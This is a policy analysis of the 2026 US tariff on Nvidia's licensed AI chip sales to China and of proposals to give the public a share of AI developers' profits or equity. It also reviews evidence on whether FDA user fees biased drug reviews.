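*US government to take 25% cut of AMD, NVIDIA AI sales* (Williams, Acton and colleagues, 2026) describes the tariff as a "novel scheme" for carrying out the December deal. The timing and the matching rate strongly support that reading. The inspection also has a security purpose, and American officials can supervise a laboratory in the United States more easily than one in Taiwan. But if the chips didn't pass through the United States, there would be no import to tax. Whether this route gets around the Constitution's ban on export taxes is a separate legal question.

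The move from an informal share to a tariff also made the charge harder to refuse. A company can decline a request that has no legal basis, but an importer has to pay a tariff to get its goods. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang told the committees Nvidia would comply with a charge if the government enacted it through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry. This is consistent with Teter's refusal to pay the 15%.

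### How much the government collected

The licences led to few sales at first. Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 by May 2026, but none had received a delivery. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted purchases to help Chinese chipmakers. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences. Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

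Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, who had become chief executive after Huang resigned, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

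Kress gave no reason. The government had issued new export rules the day before, and BigGo Finance reports that the tightening since mid-November extends to data centres in third countries that give Chinese companies remote access to computing power. If Beijing wanted the chips kept abroad while Washington was restricting remote access to them, little of the market may have been left.

No official figure for the money collected appears to be public, but Nvidia's sales suggest it is at most a little over $820 million. Licensed shipments in the quarter to July 26 were less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. Adding the $2.4 billion from the next quarter gives at most about $3.3 billion, of which the government's share is 25%.

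The true figure could be much lower, because a tariff is charged on the customs value of the goods, whereas Trump had announced a share of sales. Under US law, customs value is usually based on the price paid when goods are sold for export to the United States. If that is the price Nvidia pays its manufacturers, it is far lower than the price Chinese customers pay Nvidia. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, so its direct costs are about a quarter of its revenue. At that ratio, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be around $150 million instead of $600 million. It is unclear from published accounts which price customs officers used.

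Both amounts are small compared with what Commerce approved. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it granted licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to records that a House committee released on November 19 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped". Almost 580,000 of the chips were H200s. At a hypothetical $25,000 each, they would have brought in $14.5 billion in sales and up to $3.6 billion in tariffs.

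| Stage | Legal instrument | Charge base | Collector | When payment falls due | Money received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025, H20 and MI308 restricted | Export licence requirement | None | None | Never | None |
| August 2025, 15% announced | Export licences; no published rule for the payment | Revenue from licensed sales in China | Not announced | Not announced | At most $7.5 million from Nvidia by its November 2025 accounts, and possibly nothing |
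| December 2025, 25% announced | None yet | Sales of H200s in China | Not announced | Not announced | None |
| January 2026, tariff imposed | Section 232 proclamation, with a separate licensing rule | Customs value of the imported chips | US customs | When the chips enter the country | No official figure; at most about $820 million from Nvidia by late October 2026 |
| December 2026 | The same tariff, with tighter export rules | The same | US customs | The same | Probably nothing new from Nvidia, which has stopped shipping |

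### Who pays on $1 billion of sales

Suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion of licensed chips in China at its usual 75% gross margin, so its direct costs are $250 million. The last column shows the tariff if customs officers value the chips at their manufacturing cost.

| | No charge | 15% of sales | 25% of sales | 25% of manufacturing cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government receives | $0 | $150 million | $250 million | $62.5 million |
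| Nvidia's gross profit | $750 million | $600 million | $500 million | $687.5 million |
| Part of gross profit lost | 0% | 20% | 33% | 8% |

Nvidia makes a large profit in every column, which explains why there was so much room to negotiate. Even Trump's opening demand of 50% would have left it a gross profit of $250 million. A seller with a gross margin of 20% would lose $50 million on the same sales at a rate of 25%.

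A company has even more reason to accept the charge when it has already paid to make the chips. In August 2025 Nvidia had written off much of its H20 stock, so almost any share of the price was better than leaving the chips in a warehouse. A company has less reason to accept when production capacity is scarce. If making an H200 for China means making one fewer chip for an American customer, Nvidia gives up the profit on that sale, and a 25% charge could easily make the Chinese order the worse choice.

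Nvidia could try to pass the charge on to its buyers. To keep the same amount per chip after paying 25% of the price, it would have to raise the price by a third. This would be more profitable than absorbing the charge only if Nvidia lost less than a third of its orders. With a 15% charge, the limit would be a fifth.

Instead of buying Nvidia's chips, Chinese buyers could buy domestic ones, as their government was encouraging them to do, or rent computing power abroad. Nvidia told investors in its report for the quarter to July 26 that it had been unable to pass on any of the tariff and did not expect to. Its shareholders therefore seem to have borne the whole tariff. But this evidence comes from one seller and a few early sales, and nobody outside the company can check what it would have charged without the tariff.

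The timing of the payment also shifts some risk to the seller. Nvidia would owe a revenue share only after a customer bought the chips, but it owes the tariff when they arrive in the United States, with no refund (known as drawback) when they are re-exported. If Beijing then blocked the delivery, Nvidia could be left with the chips and the tariff bill, unless it found an American buyer and persuaded customs officers that an exemption applied.

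### Whether a government should sell a security permission

Critics of the arrangement argue that paying the US government does not make a dangerous chip sale to China safer, and that if a sale is safe, the government has no security reason to restrict it and so nothing to charge for. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said in 2025 that "export controls aren't bargaining chips". Fortune (2025) made a similar point about the 15% deal.

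The objection applies most strongly to the H20 deal. The government stopped sales of the chip in April and allowed them in August, though the chip had not changed. TechRadar's *15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip sales to go to US* noted that the deal added no security measures. The promised payment was the main visible change to the terms.

The administration's best reply is that risk comes in degrees, and its rules for the H200 set conditions besides the price. Buyers must screen their customers, a laboratory must test the chips, and China may receive at most half as many as American customers buy. The terms also forbid military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. A sale that would be too dangerous without these conditions could be acceptable with them.

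That reply defends the conditions but not the payment. If screening and testing make a sale acceptable, it would be acceptable even if the government took no share. The conditions may also be weaker in practice than on paper, since the House committee said the approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Department of War has designated as Chinese military companies.

Officials also argue that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). This argument was more convincing for the H20 than for the H200, which was Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip when the new rules came out. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that selling the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash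 over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported.

Another defence is economic. The administration said that allowing the sales would strengthen national security, and Huang has long argued that leaving the Chinese market, which he put at about $100 billion a year, damages the American technology industry. The United States may also keep some influence over Chinese companies if they build their systems around American chips. But this argument supports selling the chips without a charge, or even subsidising them, because a charge makes American chips less competitive.

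A payment could be justified if it offset the harm. Governments tax pollution partly to reduce it and partly to pay for the damage, and they allow the pollution that remains. An export charge could work the same way if officials estimated the security harm from each chip in dollars, set the rate to match, and spent the money on reducing the risk, for example by hiring more export inspectors. Nobody has reported such an estimate. The rate came from bargaining, and a 25% charge is a weak deterrent to a company that still keeps $500 million of gross profit on each $1 billion of sales.

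Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for the same 25% on its newer, more powerful Blackwell chips. A charge meant to reflect danger would presumably be higher for a more dangerous product, so a flat 25% makes more sense as a way to raise money.

Many members of Congress from both parties want a say over the licences. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block particular chip exports. By July a Senate committee had approved a defence package that included the bill, according to Forkast. On December 4 the two Republican chairmen who had questioned Huang urged Congress to pass export-control legislation before the end of the year (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

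### What carries over to AI models

The bargaining used for chip sales would be easier to repeat with frontier AI models than the method of collection. A president who can block sales of a valuable product can demand a percentage of the revenue before anyone has found a legal way to collect it, and a company losing sales every day has a reason to agree. The 2026 restrictions put Anthropic and OpenAI in roughly that position, though there is no known demand for a share of their revenue.

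The tariff would not work for models. An American developer trains its model in the United States and gives foreign customers access over the internet, so no physical good enters the country for customs to tax. The government would instead need a contract, a tax or a fee, and each would require the developer's agreement or a basis in law.

Nvidia also pays only once for each chip it sells, and the government has little power over the chip after it ships. A developer sells access to a model every day, and the government can interrupt that access at any time, as it did in June. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from a cleared model. A 25% charge on the first year's sales would cost it $250 million, but if the charge lasted as long as customers used the model, it would cost $1.25 billion over five years. The government could also demand 35% in the third year, when refusing would be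 expensive because customers would have built products on the model. A developer would therefore want a fixed rate and an end date in writing, neither of which Nvidia had in August 2025.

Because customers need continuing access to a model, its developer can monitor how they use it, block dangerous requests and close accounts, whereas a chip is hard to recall once it is in a Chinese data centre. A government can therefore attach conditions to a model that it could not enforce on a chip, and tighten them after release. That makes a conditional clearance easier to defend, though the payment still adds nothing to safety. Open-weight models are more like chips because they are also hard to recall once released.

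The same rates would hurt an AI developer much more than they hurt Nvidia, because the chip charge applied to only a small part of Nvidia's business. Even if Nvidia owed 25% on all its licensed sales to China in the quarter to July 26, the bill would have been under $223 million, or about 0.2% of its $96.2 billion revenue. A share of all revenue from a cleared model would apply to most of a developer's sales, including those to American customers.

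Nvidia also had a much higher operating margin that quarter, at 66% of revenue compared with Anthropic's adjusted 15%. On $1 billion of sales at those average margins, a 25% charge would reduce Nvidia's operating profit from $660 million to $410 million and turn Anthropic's $150 million profit into a $100 million loss. Anthropic might still accept the charge in the short run, because it would already have paid to train the model and would only need to cover the cost of serving customers. But it would then have less money to train its next model.

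The November export rules make the two cases more alike. Once the government controls remote access to chips, it is regulating a service that customers use over months or years. Cloud companies already meter that use for billing, so a government that wanted a percentage could calculate it from the metered use and would not need to bring anything through an American port.

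## The case for a public share, and the 2026 talks about one

A charge that covers only the cost of review is easy to justify, because the companies that cause the work pay for it. A government that wants billions of dollars needs a different justification. Trump's percentages for the chip sales came from bargaining, but politicians and AI companies offered more principled reasons in 2026 for giving the public a share of the industry's gains. As a case for charging at the moment of clearance, those reasons would run like this:

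1. Developers build frontier models from things the public made or paid for.
2. The models earn, or will earn, more than investors need to make the investment worthwhile.
3. Government clearance increases those earnings.
4. The government may therefore claim part of them for the public as a condition of clearance.

Nobody prominent appears to have made the whole argument for a public share. Senator Bernie Sanders bases his case mostly on public inputs, while OpenAI and Anthropic talk mainly about spreading the gains if AI makes some people very rich and others lose their jobs.

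### Whether AI depends on public inputs

Sanders argues that companies built AI on "the collective knowledge of humanity", including what tens of millions of people have written, drawn and recorded. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, which explains his bill, lists billions of books, videos, songs, photographs and social media conversations among the training material. In The Financial Express, Joseph Blasi of Rutgers University makes a similar claim about public infrastructure.

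This description is accurate, since nobody could train a language model without text that other people wrote. It is much less clear that this entitles the government to a share. Most of the text has private owners, and a novelist has a better claim to payment for the use of her novel than the Treasury does.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the public funds in Norway and Alaska hold income from resources those governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Training also doesn't use up the material, whereas Alaska can sell each barrel of oil only once. A Wikipedia article is still there after a hundred companies have trained on it. Some contributors do lose income, such as an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator. Those losses are a good reason to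 compensate those contributors, but a weaker reason to pay everybody.

Sanders would pay dividends only to Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. If the public's claim to a share rests on humanity's knowledge, France or Nigeria could make the same claim on the same company.

Google built its search engine on other people's web pages, and most governments taxed it like any other company. A defender of the public share could answer that AI is different because it may replace the people whose work trained it. That answer is reasonable, but it bases the payment on lost jobs, which a safety reviewer does not measure.

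### Whether the profits exceed what investors need

Economists call earnings above the minimum needed to attract an investment "economic rent". It is appealing to tax because investors would have put in their money without it.

Current profits show little sign of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and called a government stake in companies with such losses "a bailout in a blazer". Anthropic has done far better, but it still made an operating loss before adjustments in the third quarter of 2026.

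Judging by share prices, investors seem to expect enormous profits later. If shareholders want a return of 10% a year, a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, must eventually earn about $150 billion a year. But people who bought at that price have already paid for those profits and can expect only a normal return. Any excess went to earlier shareholders, while a new charge would fall on whoever owns the stock when the government announces it.

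Looking only at successful companies also exaggerates the excess. Suppose investors put $10 billion into each of five developers. Four fail, and after five years the fifth is worth $75 billion. The winner returned 7.5 times its investors' money, but the group as a whole turned $50 billion into $75 billion, or about 8.4% a year, which is fairly ordinary for a risky investment. If the government took 5% of the winner's stock, the group's return would fall to 7.3% a year. If it took 50%, investors as a group would lose a quarter of their money and would probably not fund similar companies again.

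A charge aimed at rent would therefore start from profit and subtract a normal return on the money invested:

Charge = rate × (profit − normal return × capital invested)

A developer with $200 billion of invested capital and a normal return of 10% would pay nothing on its first $20 billion of yearly profit. If it earned $30 billion, a 25% charge on the other $10 billion would take $2.5 billion. If it instead owed 15% of its revenue and had $120 billion in sales, it would pay $18 billion and keep $12 billion, well below the normal return.

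The government would still have to decide what counts as a normal return, and companies would argue for a high one. But companies would at least owe this charge only after they had made an excess profit. OpenAI suggested something similar in an April 2026 policy paper, whose tax ideas included "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns," according to Fortune (2026).

### Whether clearance adds to the profits

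A permission is clearly valuable when the government limits how many it gives out. A city that licenses only 1,000 taxis protects each owner from further competition, and owners will pay for that. Clearing a frontier model gives its developer no such protection, because the government can clear a competitor's model the next day.

The gain from clearance also depends on what it is compared with. Developer A in the earlier example loses about $9 million in sales for each day that the government holds back its new model. Clearance ends that daily loss, so the developer gains compared with a longer hold. Compared with no hold at all, it gains nothing and has lost the sales it missed while waiting. A government that charged for the gain would be charging the developer for relief from the government's own restriction.

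Clearance could add some value of its own. A bank may trust a model more if government experts have tested it, and the testers may find a flaw that would have caused an expensive accident. But a private auditor would charge millions of dollars for these services, not billions.

There was some evidence in the summer of 2026 that government intervention can reduce a developer's prospects. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that the export controls had made potential customers, especially in Europe, wary of relying on American models, and that many more American businesses were talking about open-source ones. This was a journalist's impression in the week the controls ended, and Anthropic's sales kept growing afterwards. An orderly review with published rules might well do less harm than a sudden ban.

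### A condition on clearance or an ordinary tax

The claim that clearance adds to profits is the only part of the argument that involves review, and it is the least convincing. Public inputs and high profits are just as good a reason to tax a developer whose model no government has examined, or a company that earns large profits from AI without training a frontier model.

Making clearance depend on payment would also force the government to keep a safe model off the market if its developer refused to pay. A tax office could instead sue the developer for the money while customers kept using the model.

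The best argument for making payment a condition of clearance is practical. Congress may never pass an AI tax, and companies can shift profits to low-tax countries, but developers cannot easily avoid a charge they must pay before selling to Americans. The same argument would apply equally well to prescription drugs, though, and Congress limits the FDA's drug fees to the cost of drug review. Overall, the case for a public share supports an ordinary tax, preferably on profits above a normal return, but gives little support to a price for clearance.

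### Sharing the gains without a review

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then mostly at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that AI developers promise part of their profits in advance. A developer that signed the clause would be bound to give away a share of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. One of the paper's illustrations used rates that rise with profits, like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume yearly world output of about $120 trillion.

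| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on that part of the profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a $200 billion profit would owe $800 million, and one with a $2 trillion profit would owe about $171 billion. Anthropic would owe nothing until its adjusted operating profit grew almost twelvefold.

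Signing a windfall clause early costs a company little, because profits large enough to trigger it are unlikely, and signing may earn some goodwill. The clause also deals well with the problem of rent, since it takes almost nothing from a company that is merely doing well. But nobody can make a company sign, and a company rich enough to owe the money could also afford to fight the contract or move its profits to an affiliate the contract doesn't cover. Voluntary limits on profit may also not last. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. No leading developer appears to have signed a windfall clause.

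A tax doesn't depend on goodwill. In a June policy paper on AI and jobs, Anthropic (2026) lists levies on AI use "measured by tokens, compute, or revenue" among possible sources of government income if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, but says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. None of the paper's ideas involves a charge for reviewing models.

The choice of what to tax has large effects. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 5% to the $20 that Anthropic charges for that much Opus 5.5 output, but it would double the price of a model that costs $1, so it would push customers towards expensive models. A tax on computing would reach open-weight models, because somebody has to run them, but it would also apply to experiments that never earn anything. A 1% tax on revenue would raise $1.2 billion a year from the five developers in the earlier example, 12 times the cost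 of their review programme, but it would have the same problem with loss-making companies as a revenue share.

### OpenAI's fund and its reported offer of 5%

OpenAI's April paper proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund could hold shares in companies that use AI as well as in those that build it. OpenAI left open where the money would come from. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's web page introducing the paper, calls the paper's ideas "early and exploratory".

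In early 2025, Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in private that the government could hold shares in AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, which revealed the talks on June 4, 2026. Its unnamed sources said the discussions were mainly about companies giving up the shares voluntarily, and that the legal mechanism was unclear.

The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, as Reuters relayed in *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, that stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. A person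 familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

That is a large gift, but it amounts to little per person. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, OpenAI's shares would provide about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly $6 for each American.

The stake would not have given the government control of OpenAI. The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the company and legally controls it. If OpenAI had issued new shares to the government, the foundation's stake would have fallen to 24.7%.

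OpenAI's stated reason is that the public should share in the gains from AI. Investors told Axios that the offer seemed like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Kahn thought OpenAI might also hope to head off Sanders. These are guesses about motive, though they fit the circumstances. Altman had wanted something like this well before the government held up any of his models, so he may have sincerely wanted the fund and also welcomed the goodwill.

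### Sanders's tax paid in stock

Sanders described his plan on June 1 and released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. The act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. The public would then own 50% of each company, so a company that paid with new shares would have to double its share count.

The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million in yearly gross receipts from AI, including data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics as well as models. A company even slightly above that threshold would give up half its stock. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, according to Leddy, so that the tax applied only to the AI part. A company that failed to hand over the shares would owe an extra $1 million, which is tiny compared with the value of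 half a large company.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates the fund's initial value at $7 trillion and says a 5% yearly payout would give each American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, but the companies might not have the cash. The fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). At its listing price, half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, and 5% of that is $37.5 billion. Since the other shareholders would get the same dividend per share, Anthropic would have to pay out $75 billion a year in total, more than its current annualized revenue.

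Sanders' office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any loss in their value. This is only partly true. Taxpayers would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and so would bear half of any loss.

The plan would also create a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, which would use the fund's votes to block company decisions it thought harmful. With half the votes, it could probably stop a release even if no law required a review. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that this would amount to a new regulatory regime for the technology industry. Sanders would probably accept that description, since he wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no".

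A milder alternative to the bill is a similar, earlier proposal by two law professors for a tax payable in stock. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University, told The Financial Express that their approach would not give the government a controlling stake.

Roll Call wrote that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

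### What the Trump administration considered

Trump confirmed the talks on June 5. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner of the companies, and that he was considering dividend payments, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*. People in the industry had mentioned stakes of 1–5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026) reported that on June 10 Trump said he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" about "giving back something to the public" and expected them to agree. Mitchell's *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (2026) noted the same day that the executives had reportedly not received invitations.

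Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). Trump Accounts are tax-deferred investment accounts for American children that Congress authorised in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Individual children would own the shares under Bessent's plan, whereas under Lutnick's a government fund would own them and future politicians could argue over the income.

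Lutnick's plan also followed a failed proposal for a sovereign wealth fund. Trump asked Bessent and Lutnick for that proposal in 2025, and the White House rejected parts of what they sent, according to CBS News' *Bessent and Lutnick sent plan for U.S. sovereign wealth fund*. Officials abandoned the broader idea that year amid concerns about the national debt, Mueller reports.

Trump was vaguer on July 6, when he said AI companies would make "a contribution to the people of our country". He then told Bessent "You know what I'm talking about" and declined to explain (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). A "contribution" could be shares, cash or a share of profits. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President Vance had said Trump preferred equity to cash payouts, so shares are the most likely meaning.

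#### Companies and critics

Few other companies showed interest. Executives at Microsoft and Meta received the idea coldly, according to Mueller. A person familiar with the matter told NOTUS in June that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration, and a source told Reuters the same in July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. Trump had said on June 5 that he had "spoken to all of them". His statement and the sources' accounts can both be true if he spoke to Anthropic about something else, or too briefly for the company to count it as talks.

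Anthropic does not oppose the principle. In its June paper, it suggests funding public investment accounts in more ways, "including with equity in AI companies". It prefers accounts that would start with children and extend to young adults and workers in exposed jobs, which is close to Bessent's idea.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected most forcefully. He joked that he could almost support the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass job losses (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He feared that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and let officials use AI to rewrite history, monitor Americans and withhold benefits from people who misbehaved.

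Sacks' objection is about control, so it is much stronger against 50% of the votes than against 5% of the shares. A small non-voting stake would give officials no formal say in what a model tells its users. They might still have informal influence, but the events of June suggest they can get that without owning a stake.

Some Republicans in Congress were doubtful too. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the idea a "head-scratcher". Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, thought it too modest and told NOTUS that the government should force the companies to hand over 50%.

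### The Intel model

The administration had already become a shareholder in at least ten companies, NOTUS reported, and officials were proudest of Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each. The grants came under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip production. By July 2026 the shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios, during a broad rally in chip stocks.

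Intel received about $8.9 billion in exchange for its shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable grants for the government to convert. Buying 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation would have cost almost five times as much as the Intel stake. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that the industry's high valuations make such a deal harder. The government could instead ask for the shares for free, but that would be a donation or a tax. Axios wrote that a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress.

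The Commerce Department kept using the Intel approach where it had money to offer. In late July it planned to require equity from seven technology companies as an explicit condition of federal funding, according to *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* (Nitzberg, 2026). A company could turn down the money and keep selling its products, whereas a developer that refused a condition on clearance could not sell its new model.

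### What came of the proposals

| Proposal | First public report | Public share | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | April 2026 | Not set | Company proposal |
| Sanders's tax | June 1 | 50%, compulsory | Bill, not passed |
| Administration's talks with companies | June 4 | 1–5% mentioned | No announced agreement |
| OpenAI's offer | July 2 | 5%, voluntary | Reported offer, no announced transfer |
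| Trump's "contribution" | July 6 | Not stated | No announced terms |

No AI developer appears to have given the government stock or a share of its profits under any of these proposals, and it is unclear whether officials and OpenAI kept talking after July.

A voluntary gift has become harder for Anthropic since it listed in November. Its directors previously had to satisfy a fairly small group of investors, but they would now have to explain to shareholders who paid $83 or more a share why they should own a smaller part of the company.

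### Whether the talks were linked to clearance

OpenAI's offer became public six days after the company limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a week before the model's general release on July 9. The timing looks suspicious, but none of the public proposals mentions clearance, so any link would have to be unwritten.

The first of the three linkage tests is whether the government withholds clearance from a developer that doesn't pay. Most of the evidence suggests it doesn't. Anthropic had both its models back by July 1, reportedly without discussing a stake, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 without any announced transfer of shares. Altman had also raised the idea of a stake more than a year before either restriction, and Bessent and Lutnick were discussing what to do with the shares before the export controls began.

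An offer could still have made officials friendlier to OpenAI. Comparing the two companies' waiting times can't show whether it did, because Anthropic had to withdraw working products over a reported weakness, while OpenAI was preparing a launch. Mueller thought the export controls could become "a stepping stone" to public equity if Trump chose to use pressure, but nothing public suggests that this has happened.

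The amount the government receives from any fixed stake depends partly on clearance. Each 1% rise in OpenAI's value would have made the government's 5% stake worth $426 million more. Axios warned that if the government accepted the stake, it would have a vested interest in its decisions about OpenAI's models. The government did not own the shares when it cleared GPT-5.6, so any such interest was still only prospective.

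The clearest warning comes from the third test, whether the same official decides both the payment and the clearance. Lutnick led the work on Anthropic's export controls and reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Altman also reportedly raised the government stake with officials including Lutnick and Bessent. He confirmed the contacts about the model himself, saying on July 9 that he had had a "collaborative back and forth" with both men in the weeks before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The accounts of the stake talks come from unnamed sources. No published account describes the two subjects coming up in the same conversation, but nothing in the process would have prevented it.

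## Whether payment biases the review

A payment can distort a review even if nobody strikes a deal. An agency that depends on developers' fees may review their models leniently. A government that takes a share of a model's sales earns nothing if it blocks the model, so it has a financial reason to approve it. An official who can hold a model back may instead delay a safe one until its developer pays or makes some other concession.

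A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a strict deadline limits how long an official can delay a model but may rush the testers. Nobody has measured these effects for AI, since no government appears to have charged a developer for a review. The best evidence comes from American drug approvals and pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Drug fees and rushed decisions

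The FDA reviewed drugs faster after companies began paying fees in 1992 in return for review deadlines. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Some of this drop would probably have happened without the fees, because approval times were already falling by about 1.7% a year, according to Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues' *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*. That trend alone would have cut the average to about 28 months by 2001, leaving roughly nine months to be explained by the fees, the deadlines and anything else that changed.

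A faster decision can still be unbiased, so researchers looked at what happened to the drugs after approval. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later required a "black box" warning, its strongest, or if the drug left the market. They initially reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

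After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had problems (about 13 drugs), compared with 5% of the 226 others (about 11). At a 5% rate, four or five of the near-deadline drugs would have had problems, so the finding depends on about nine drugs. Carpenter admitted that he had left out four or five black box warnings and said the FDA's own records had missed others, and a few such errors matter when the numbers are this small.

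A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), has much better evidence on timing, drawn from records of 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under a six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight the approval rate had dropped almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the deadlines. For standard drugs, the peak was in month 12 until 1997, when the deadline changed to ten months and the peak moved to month ten.

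Carpenter and colleagues studied the safety of 337 drugs from the deadline years. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this is because work on labels and risk plans comes late in a review and may get too little attention when time is short.

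Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they dealt with both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had already criticised the 2008 study on the agency's behalf, so he was not neutral, but Carpenter was also defending his own work. It seems clear that deadlines change when the FDA decides, but whether they make its decisions worse is still in dispute.

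#### Whether faster approval was worth it

Even if deadlines let some bad drugs through, patients may have benefited overall because they got good drugs sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the fee laws were worth $7–11 billion to drug companies and $7–20 billion to consumers. They estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs cost at most about 56,000. The upper limit on the loss assumes that the fee laws caused every safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

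Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, estimate the gain at $18–31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion, so even their highest cost estimate is below their lowest estimate of the gain.

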